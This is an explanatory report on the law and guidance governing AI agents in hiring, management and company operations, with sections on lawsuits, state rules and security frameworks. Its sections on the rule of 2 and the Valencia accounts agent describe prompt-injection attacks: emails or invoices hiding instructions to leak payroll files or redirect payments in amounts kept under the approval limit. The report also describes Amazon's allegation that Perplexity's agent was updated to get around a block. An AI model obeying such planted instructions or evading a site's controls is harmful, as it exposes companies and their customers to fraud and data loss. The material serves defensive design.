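The incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic do not excuse OpenAI, because a company cannot defend an unlawful practice by showing that its competitors do the same. Those incidents could still influence what a judge considers reasonable. OpenAI's case stands out for the number of agents that worked together and the warnings that came before the attack.

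### Where the case stands

Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court ruling had been reported by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's first filing could come in mid-December. OpenAI may ask the judge to dismiss the claims, arguing that it broke neither law even if every allegation is true. The public nuisance claim is more vulnerable to that argument.

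## Agents that hire and manage workers

The main US lawsuit over AI in hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, relies on federal discrimination laws that are decades older than AI agents. States and cities have since added rules on notice, record-keeping and human review. Most of these rules are written for a single decision about a person, while a recruiting agent makes a series of them.

### Mobley v. Workday

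In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its recruiting software discriminated by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

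Mobley's surviving federal claims are for disparate impact. Under this theory, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it excludes a protected group at a much higher rate without adequate justification. Mobley does not have to prove that anyone at Workday intended to discriminate.

Derek Mobley had to explain why he could sue Workday under federal anti-discrimination laws. These laws mostly regulate employers, and he does not allege that Workday was his employer, as Law and the Workplace (2025) notes. But they also cover an employer's "agent", in the older legal sense of a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated a traditional part of their own job to it, such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet that a recruiter uses to sort names would not qualify, because the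 recruiter still chooses among the applicants.

The ruling let the case continue but did not find that Workday had discriminated. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the decision partly to the court's wish to avoid gaps in liability, and expects it to expand the liability of AI vendors considerably. Employers remain liable for their own hiring, but only the developer is connected to every rejection made with its software. A fault in software that hundreds of employers share may show up only in their combined results, and a rejected applicant sees only one result from each employer.

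Under the ruling, a developer's risk of liability depends on how much of the employer's job its product takes over. A company that sells an agent to interview and reject applicants is at greater risk than one whose software only ranks CVs. The company that trained the general-purpose model inside the interviewing agent has a good defence, because no employer asked it to choose staff.

### The fight over a nationwide group

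In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide "collective action" on the age claim, which people aged 40 or over can join by opting in. According to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, she found them similar enough because Workday's AI had allegedly been used to score, sort, rank or screen them all. Workday could challenge that finding once both sides had exchanged evidence.

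In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had already taken that view, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin allowed the age claim anyway, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can raise the point again after a final judgment, so the claim could still fail on appeal even if the applicants win at trial.

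In June, Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Workday had argued that the state's law did not cover its screening of out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. According to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026), she held that the company could be liable for discrimination that occurred at its California headquarters. The ruling would matter to the many AI developers based in the state.

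The applicants asked for class certification in September (Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability and could include millions of people. Workday opposed them on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's main arguments:

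- Two different companies built the three challenged features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on.
- Recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court could only decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.
- For most people in the collective, there is no evidence that the AI features ever scored them.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

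The third point could remove many people from the case. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, whatever software the employer uses. The useful comparison would test whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, when a feature was on. Nobody has made this comparison, because the data that Workday and others handed over contains no ages. The applicants' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

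Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she rejects the group claims, individuals can still sue, but few could afford to examine a hiring system over a single lost job.

The federal government is unlikely to bring such cases itself. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law at work, supported Mobley earlier in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits can still proceed, but the order leaves more of the enforcement to applicants and the states.

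### California's civil rights and privacy rules

California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They clarify that using such a system can violate state law if it harms applicants or employees because of a protected characteristic (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). Employers must keep the data from these systems for at least four years.

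In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for discrimination if it has at least five employees. California's AI employment regulations define an agent as someone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", which is close to the test in *Mobley*. An earlier draft would also have made designers and sellers liable for aiding discrimination and required them to keep data, but the state's Civil Rights Council dropped both proposals (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025, *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*). A developer can therefore be liable for doing part of the employer's job, but not simply for selling software.

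The regulations make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, though they do not require employers to test. The quality and recency of the tests also matter, as does what the employer did about the results. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* reports doubts that there are enough credible outside auditors to meet the demand. With agents, keeping tests recent may be the harder problem, because even a careful test in March is weak evidence about an agent whose developer replaced the underlying model in June.

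California's privacy rules on automated decision-making give people more information, but they apply to fewer employers. They cover businesses with yearly revenue above about $26.6 million and some others that trade heavily in personal data. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, including hiring and firing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with three duties:

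- **Notice.** The business must explain beforehand that it will use the technology, what for and how it works.
- **Opt-out.** People can refuse to have the technology decide about them. A business need not offer this if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. There is also an exception for hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, provided that they work as intended and do not discriminate unlawfully.
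- **Access.** On request, the business must explain how the technology reached its result about that person.

These duties apply only when the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* warns that a nominal human review is not enough to avoid them. The reviewer must understand the output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An employer can therefore avoid the duties by giving a recruiter real control, but it would have trouble showing that control if the recruiter approved 500 rejections in ten minutes.

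### Illinois and New York City

Illinois HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, in decisions from recruitment to dismissal. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The law does not require an audit, but employers must give notice that they are using AI for these decisions, though the statute refers to notice to "an employee" and leaves the details to state regulators.

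Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city to have an independent bias audit from the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor does not have to check age or disability, so an audit could miss most of what Mobley alleges. An employer can also keep using a tool with poor results, although other discrimination laws still apply.

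The main study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues. In it, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, and found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test and doesn't have to publish its reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posted no report or notice is exempt or ignoring the law.

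For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. Interviewees said that the definitions of the tools and of an independent auditor were unclear, and that it was hard to get data from the companies that sell the software. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they help explain why so few audits appeared.

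The city has done little to make up for this. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day and cites a critical December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The auditors re-examined 32 companies that city officials had already reviewed and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, where the officials had found one. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line were misrouted.

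Local Law 144 shows the risk of regulating recruiting agents mainly through disclosure, because an employer can put a recruiter nominally in charge, conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing. Connecticut has since taken a simpler approach. According to Mills, its SB 5 has, since 1 October 2026, barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect

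Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems' impact. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. By then xAI had sued the state in federal court, and the Attorney General had said he would not enforce the law over the summer while its replacement was pending, as Lowenstein Sandler recounts.

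Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The 2024 Act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). So in early December 2026, Colorado employers have no duties under either law.

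Colorado's SB 26-189 applies when software processes personal data to "materially influence" an important decision about someone. Its main duties are to disclose the technology, explain an unfavourable result, let the person correct wrong data and offer meaningful human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The law no longer includes a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that many industries are exempt and that only the Attorney General can enforce the law.

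The 2024 Act would have required a company to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The new Act leaves much of that work to rejected applicants, who must notice a bad result, ask about it and request a review. This process works better for factual errors, such as a CV that the software misread, than for bias, which one person's file rarely reveals.

### The "No Robo Bosses" bills

The California Legislature has concentrated on how employers manage and fire people. It passed its first attempt, *Senate Bill No. 7* (SB 7, 2025), in September 2025. The bill would have required employers to give workers written notice at least 30 days before introducing an automated decision system, keep a list of all such systems, and tell job applicants if one would help decide on their application. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss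 someone.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about unregulated automated decisions, but wrote that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and did not directly address misuse (HR Dive). Industry groups had estimated it would cost employers more than $1 billion (Fisher Phillips). CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and called for a "thoughtful, targeted approach".

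Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, followed it with SB 947 in 2026. The Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14 and the Senate passed it 28 to 10, according to McNerney's office, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. Unions had warned that Newsom's decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of the nine, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

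The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) sets out each side's case as of June. The unions cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. The figures are rough at best, because the survey came from ResumeBuilder, a company that sells CV services. McNerney gave a more telling example, in which an automated system locked a Californian software developer out of his office and computer because of an error in his employer's data. The developer lost three weeks' pay before the company resolved the problem.

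Employers replied that the bill would raise costs, expose even small firms to expensive lawsuits over any mistake, and discourage tools that could reduce bias. They also argued that it was not tailored to dismissals based solely on automated tools. Those were fair criticisms of the June version, which also restricted the use of personal data in setting pay and let workers sue. The legislature removed both provisions before Newsom signed the bill.

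The final text of SB 947, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), applies from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or concludes that the output is wrong or misleading. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

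The human check is limited because the reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data that produced it, instead of with personnel files, interviews or an employee's work. Suppose a warehouse uses an agent to assign shifts, record attendance and recommend dismissals. If the agent assigned an employee to a shift without telling her and then recorded her as absent, a manager who checked only the agent's records would find support for dismissing her. The June version would have required an independent investigation.

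SB 947 also leaves out hiring, so it does not require the notice to applicants that SB 7 included. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Once they show that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

### The EU's rule on automated dismissal

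The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter about dismissal but covers only digital labour platforms, such as apps that assign deliveries and taxi rides. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful, though an algorithm can still supply the evidence. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and the worker can demand a review and a reply within two weeks.

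The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees, which matters because many platforms treat their workers as self-employed. The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from using data to predict whether they will join a union. It requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

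EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive by itself generally does not bind private companies, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline may not yet be able to rely on the ban against a platform.

The law will be hardest to apply when no single decision looks like a dismissal. An agent could offer a courier slightly fewer jobs each week until he can no longer earn a living, without closing his account. The directive's ban on decisions of "equivalent detriment" might cover the overall result, but the courier would first have to prove that the reductions were connected. The directive does not cover an ordinary office or factory that uses an agent to manage its own staff, though the AI Act's employment category covers many such systems and EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions.

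### A recruiting agent in California

Suppose a Sacramento company with 400 employees and $90 million in yearly revenue needs ten warehouse supervisors. It buys a recruiting agent that searches online profiles and invites people to apply, and 600 people do. The agent screens their applications, interviews 200 applicants by voice, recommends 30 and rejects the other 570 itself. A manager then meets the 30.

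From January 2027, the duties would look like this:

| Step | The employer | The agent's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Gives notice under the privacy rules and assesses the privacy risks; should test for bias | Must supply facts for the risk assessment if it trained the tool on personal data |
| Search | Must not exclude protected groups, for example by inviting mostly men | Can be directly liable for discrimination, because finding candidates is part of the employer's job |
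| Screening | Must not use criteria with an unjustified disparate impact; offers an opt-out unless an exception applies | Same liability |
| Interview | Must accommodate disabilities and avoid questions likely to reveal one; needs consent to record a confidential call | Same liability |
| Rejection | Must explain on request how the agent reached its result | Same liability; may have to help the employer reconstruct what happened |
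| Afterwards | Keeps the data for four years | No separate duty merely as the seller |

Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* quotes a warning in the civil rights regulations that a system which analyses tone of voice or facial expression may discriminate. This is a particular risk in interviews. Johnson reports that a Kaiser Permanente call centre employee with a hoarse voice struggled with software that scored her empathy. A recruiting agent could reject a hoarse applicant for the same reason, probably without her learning why.

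SB 947 would not apply to any of these steps, but if the Sacramento company kept the agent to supervise the ten new employees, the law would apply to any dismissals from July 2027 onward.

Several of the duties, including the one on human involvement, fit this chain of decisions badly. The manager met 30 people, but nobody at the company considered the other 570, so their rejections should count as automated decisions. The company might argue that the agent did not replace human judgment because a manager made the hiring decision, but that is true only for the 30. The people whose profiles the agent read and passed over are even harder to protect, because they never applied and may not know the agent considered them.

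A hiring process can fail a bias test overall even when each step passes. Under a common federal rule of thumb, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. If women get through the search, the screening and the interview at 90% of men's rate each time, every step passes when the company tests it alone, but across all three women succeed at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of men's rate. California's regulations refer to a "substantial disparity" without giving a number, so the company would be unwise to rely on three separate passes.

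Records and explanations also need to cover every step the agent takes. The agent might reject a candidate after the interview because of a note it made during the search, perhaps a wrong guess about why she left her last job. The final score would not reveal the mistake. Waddell and colleagues read the four-year rule as covering data "used in or resulting from" the system, which would seem to include the agent's notes. A company that saved only scores and rejection letters would risk breaking the rule and would struggle to answer a request for an explanation.

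The last difficulty is that an opt-out may take effect too late. Where the right to opt out applies, a business has up to 15 business days to stop using the technology on someone who objects, but the agent can screen, interview and reject an applicant in an afternoon. The business could easily fix this by holding all rejections for a few weeks, which would also give a recruiter time to review some of them.

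## Agents that do employees' work

An agent that pays invoices, writes code or answers customers usually works inside a company's systems, using login details the company gave it. The law treats the agent as software, so the company must comply with data protection, security and financial rules whether an employee or an agent does the job. Those rules rarely specify what a company may let an agent do alone. Three government texts from 2026 give more detailed advice, but none is binding.

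### Whether China has binding rules for workplace agents

Chinese regulators published a series of documents on agents in 2026, which makes China an obvious place to look for binding rules. In May, three central agencies issued implementation guidelines, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). A national standard for connecting agents followed in June and gives them "digital ID cards", according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). In July, a standards committee issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a convention that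 ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) calls self-regulatory.

China's binding rules on AI that simulates a human personality took effect on 15 July. They cover companions and other services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and expressly exclude work assistants and customer service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules are easy to mistake for a law on workplace agents because the chatbots Doubao and Qwen were due to close their personalised "AI agents" on the same day, according to announcements reported in Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026).

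By December 2026 China had a good deal of official advice on workplace agents but, judging by these documents, no binding law written for them. Chinese companies still have a reason to follow the advice. The Supreme People's Court makes liability for generative AI software depend on fault, and according to the official commentary on its opinion, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers (Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A company that ignored official security guidelines would presumably find it harder to show that it had been careful.

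### Three texts written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, including agents bought from a vendor. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

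The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six security agencies, including the US agencies CISA and the National Security Agency. It is the most cautious of the three texts. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. In February 2026 it published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which covers agents that handle personal data.

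| | IMDA | CISA and partners | AEPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The least access the task needs, and no more than the person authorising it has | The least access the task needs, checked again at each request | A defined set of data and tools for each purpose |
| Approval points | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | High-impact actions; people decide which ones, never the agent | Much the same as IMDA's |
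| Logs | Each step, with priority for risky ones such as payments; no deletion of failures | Tool calls, reasoning, decisions and changes in access; the agent cannot write to the log | Data, sources and services used at each step, with limits on how long to keep them |
| Testing | Whole workflows, many times, before and after release | Simulated attacks, and checks on whether the agent can evade safeguards | Fixed test cases with known correct results |
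| Accountability | Set duties for leaders, product teams, security staff and users | A written policy on who is legally accountable and who owns the risk | The company chooses the agent's degree of autonomy and documents its reasons |

The AEPD cites Singapore's framework, and its list of actions that need approval is nearly identical to Singapore's, down to the example of an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It is therefore better to treat their agreement on approval points as one proposal that a second regulator found sensible than as two independent conclusions.

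The security agencies want comprehensive logs, since investigators may need them to work out which of several agents made a mistake. The AEPD, however, warns that logs can hold data about customers and build up a profile of the employees who use the agent. A company could satisfy both by recording which document an agent opened without copying its contents, and by deleting the entries on a schedule.

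### The rule of 2

The AEPD's most specific advice is a test called the rule of 2. An agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision:

- process information from sources that the company does not control
- access sensitive information
- take actions automatically, inside or outside the company.

The rule defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, if an agent can search a company's files and answer emails by itself, an outsider could email it an instruction to attach the payroll file, and the agent might do so. The same email would do much less damage if the agent couldn't open the payroll file or if a person had to approve each reply.

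The idea comes from a 2021 rule for writing secure browser software, which Meta and others later adapted for agents. The AEPD presents it as a minimum. If an agent can access sensitive data and act on it, it needs guarantees that nobody has tampered with its sources, even if it reads only trusted ones. Passing the test also doesn't establish compliance with the GDPR, because a secure agent can still use more personal data than it needs.

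### How guidance gains legal force

Official guidance can acquire legal force in at least three ways. One is that a court can consider whether a company followed recognised advice when deciding whether it took reasonable care. Ohio wrote a version of this into a 2018 statute, which gives companies a defence to some data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST.

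Contracts can make voluntary guidance binding. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires contractors that hold certain sensitive information to follow NIST's security guidance. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in its defence and NASA contracts. A company buying agents could require the vendor to give each one its own identity and keep the logs that CISA and its partners recommend.

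Regulators can also rely on guidance when they apply a broad law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the hotel company Wyndham under a general ban on unfair business practices after hackers broke into the company's systems three times. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of the security the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that argument, partly because an FTC guidebook had advised against many of the practices in question.

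These examples concern ordinary cybersecurity guidance, which had been around longer than the texts on agents. A judge might give less weight to advice that is only months old and that its writers expect to revise. The Spanish guidance could gain legal force most directly, because the AEPD can already fine companies for inadequate security under the GDPR. A Spanish company whose agent broke the rule of 2 would probably have to explain why its security was adequate anyway.

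### An accounts agent with a payment limit

Suppose a kitchenware wholesaler in Valencia receives 400 invoices a day by email. Its AI accounts agent checks each one against the company's orders and deliveries, and may pay invoices of up to €2,000 without human approval.

The limit does not satisfy the rule of 2, because the agent still reads invoices from outsiders, can look up suppliers' confidential bank details and makes payments by itself. A fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to pay a different account. With 50 such invoices for €1,990 each, the company could lose €99,500 without any payment exceeding the limit.

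The wholesaler could have a person release every payment, but the agent would then save it much less work. It could instead accept invoices only through a portal that verifies the supplier and passes the agent only a few fixed fields, such as the order number and amount. The agent would never see free text, so an attacker would have little room to hide instructions.

The wholesaler could also keep the bank details away from the agent. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, does this with its payroll agent, according to IMDA. The agent works with reference numbers for employees, while separate secure hardware holds their salaries and account details. Each month the human resources director issues an authorisation, which includes a ceiling on the total transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside it. This design would protect the wholesaler's bank details but would not by itself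 stop the agent from paying a false invoice, so the other controls would still matter.

**Permissions.** The agent should have its own login, not the accounts manager's. It should be able to read invoices and orders and to pay existing suppliers, but not to add suppliers or change bank details. The payment system, not the agent's instructions, should enforce the €2,000 limit. Under IMDA's rule of thumb, a manager who can approve payments only up to €1,000 could not give the agent a €2,000 limit.

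A person should approve any payment that exceeds the limit, has no matching order or goes to a new account. The company also needs a daily ceiling, perhaps €60,000, to catch a run of small false invoices. If nobody is available to approve a payment, the payment should wait. IMDA's framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it allows a limit like this one because it also describes agents that need approval only above a set amount.

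The log for each payment should show the invoice, the matching order, the tools the agent used and the name of anyone who approved the payment. The agent should not be able to edit or delete these entries.

CISA and its partners might object to the whole arrangement, because they accept agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their cautionary examples, a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. The wholesaler's agent has far narrower access, and a single payment of €2,000 is arguably low-risk. But bank details are hard to call non-sensitive, so the version that hides them from the agent fits the agencies' advice best.

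### When the agent handles personal data or works in a bank

The wholesaler probably handles some personal data, because an invoice from a freelance designer contains her name, address and bank details. The GDPR therefore applies even if most suppliers are large companies. If the same agent worked in an EU bank, the bank would also have to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on financial firms' technology that has applied since January 2025.

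| | Added by the GDPR | Added by DORA in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Access only to the personal data that the task requires | Access only for legitimate and approved tasks |
| Approvals | Extra safeguards if the agent alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone | Testing and approval of changes to the system |
| Logs | Limits on retention; people can ask for their own data | Systems that quickly detect unusual activity |
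| Incidents | Report to the authority, normally within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | First report of a major incident within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of learning of it |
| Vendor | A contract governing how it processes personal data | An entry in a register of technology contracts; audit rights if the function is critical or important |
| Accountability | The company must be able to demonstrate compliance | The bank's management body has final responsibility |

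Banks must therefore already do much of what the three texts recommend, though the existing rules are more general. DORA does not mention AI agents, but a bank that let an agent use an administrator's login would have trouble arguing that it had restricted access to approved tasks.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Paying the designer on time would hardly qualify, but classifying her as a fraud risk and stopping all her payments might. The rule may still apply if a person simply accepts the agent's answer. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

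The AEPD does not consider a data protection impact assessment compulsory for every agent. Whether one is needed depends on what the agent does with the data. The wholesaler might not need one for an agent that handles invoices, but might need one if the agent also handled employees' medical expenses.

Limiting an agent to the data it needs is also difficult in practice. IMDA describes trials by Google and the Singapore government in which an agent filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not ask for, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required. An agent that answers customers may also store details of one person's complaint in its memory and reveal them to another. The AEPD recommends separating the memory by purpose, case or user.

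The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but financial laws impose some similar duties. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation. A written limit of $2,000 could count as general authorisation, but the company would need evidence that the agent kept to it. The FTC's Safeguards Rule requires mortgage brokers and other non-bank financial firms to control access to customer information and log what authorised users do.

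Some banks do not let their agents make decisions. OCBC, a Singaporean bank, told IMDA that agents at its private banking subsidiary read clients' tax and property documents and draft a memo on where the clients' wealth came from. The agents cannot start work by themselves or accept a client, and people check the extracted figures and the final memo.

### Whether human approval works

All three texts rely on people to approve the riskiest actions, but that only helps if those people review the actions carefully. IMDA warns that approvers can suffer from alert fatigue and automation bias, especially when an agent has been reliable in the past. The AEPD asks companies to give reviewers the authority, training, information and time to disagree with the agent, and to protect them from pressure to agree.

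Time is the easiest of these to calculate. If a clerk at the wholesaler had to approve all 400 invoices and spent 30 seconds on each, the work would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. If only 30 unusual invoices needed approval, the clerk could spend more than six minutes on each in the same time, which would be enough to call a supplier about a changed bank account.

Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent switch to full automatic approval more often than new users do. This is good evidence that many people will stop approving each step when they can. But the data does not show how many bad actions either group caught, and programmers who choose their own settings may behave differently from clerks whose employer requires them to approve payments.

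The organisations in IMDA's 2026 case studies have moved in the same direction. To reduce the mental load on approvers, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, now lets its programmers run coding agents in sandboxes, where the agents can execute some commands without asking. The software company Dayos sorts requests to its IT support agent by risk. The agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

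These case studies are weaker evidence than Anthropic's data because the companies describe their own systems, and neither GovTech nor Dayos reports how many errors its approvers missed. The case studies do show that an organisation can require approval for only a minority of actions and still get useful work from an agent.

An approval can also become outdated. Users of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can permanently approve a type of command for a project. A later command might begin the same way but end with something harmful, so Tencent added a check that requires new approval when a command looks suspicious. The accounts agent has the same problem if a clerk approves a supplier once and the supplier's bank details later change.

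IMDA suggests checking whether people are still paying attention by tracking how often they reject the agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. But rejection rates are hard to interpret. If one request in 200 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject 0.5% of them, and so might a careless one who rejects a few at random. A better test is to mix false invoices with the real ones and count how many the clerk catches. If the clerk approved eight of the 20 false invoices planted each month, the wholesaler would know that approval was failing, and could lower the agent's limit or send the clerk fewer requests.

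Approval therefore looks most useful for a few unusual actions that a person has time to investigate. For the hundreds of routine payments, a fixed list of suppliers and a daily ceiling in the payment system would protect the wholesaler better, because they work as well on the four-hundredth invoice as on the first.

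## Agents on other companies' websites: Amazon v. Perplexity

A customer may want an AI agent to shop on a website whose owner wants to keep agents out. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an injunction that would have barred an agent made by Perplexity, an AI company, from customers' Amazon accounts. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had applied the main US anti-hacking law to AI agents. The judges concluded that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers, so they did not decide whether an agent needs the website's permission.

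### How the agent shopped

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It works much like Google Chrome but includes an optional agent, the Assistant. A customer could, for example, tell the Assistant to find and buy a kettle for under $40.

The case depended on which computer does what. The clearest account is in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and others in support of Perplexity. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant, on the same computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the customer's password stays on their computer.

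Amazon had objected to Perplexity's agents before Comet existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer wrote that Perplexity had placed customers' orders in 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, and had agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent working in customers' accounts and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

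Amazon alleges that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome in its "user-agent string", a line of text that a browser sends to tell a website what it is. That alone is weak evidence of deceit, because Comet uses the same open-source code as Chrome, and other browsers that use this code also identify themselves as Chrome. The update would be much stronger evidence if Perplexity knowingly altered the string after the block, but the companies dispute whether it did.

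### Whose permission counts

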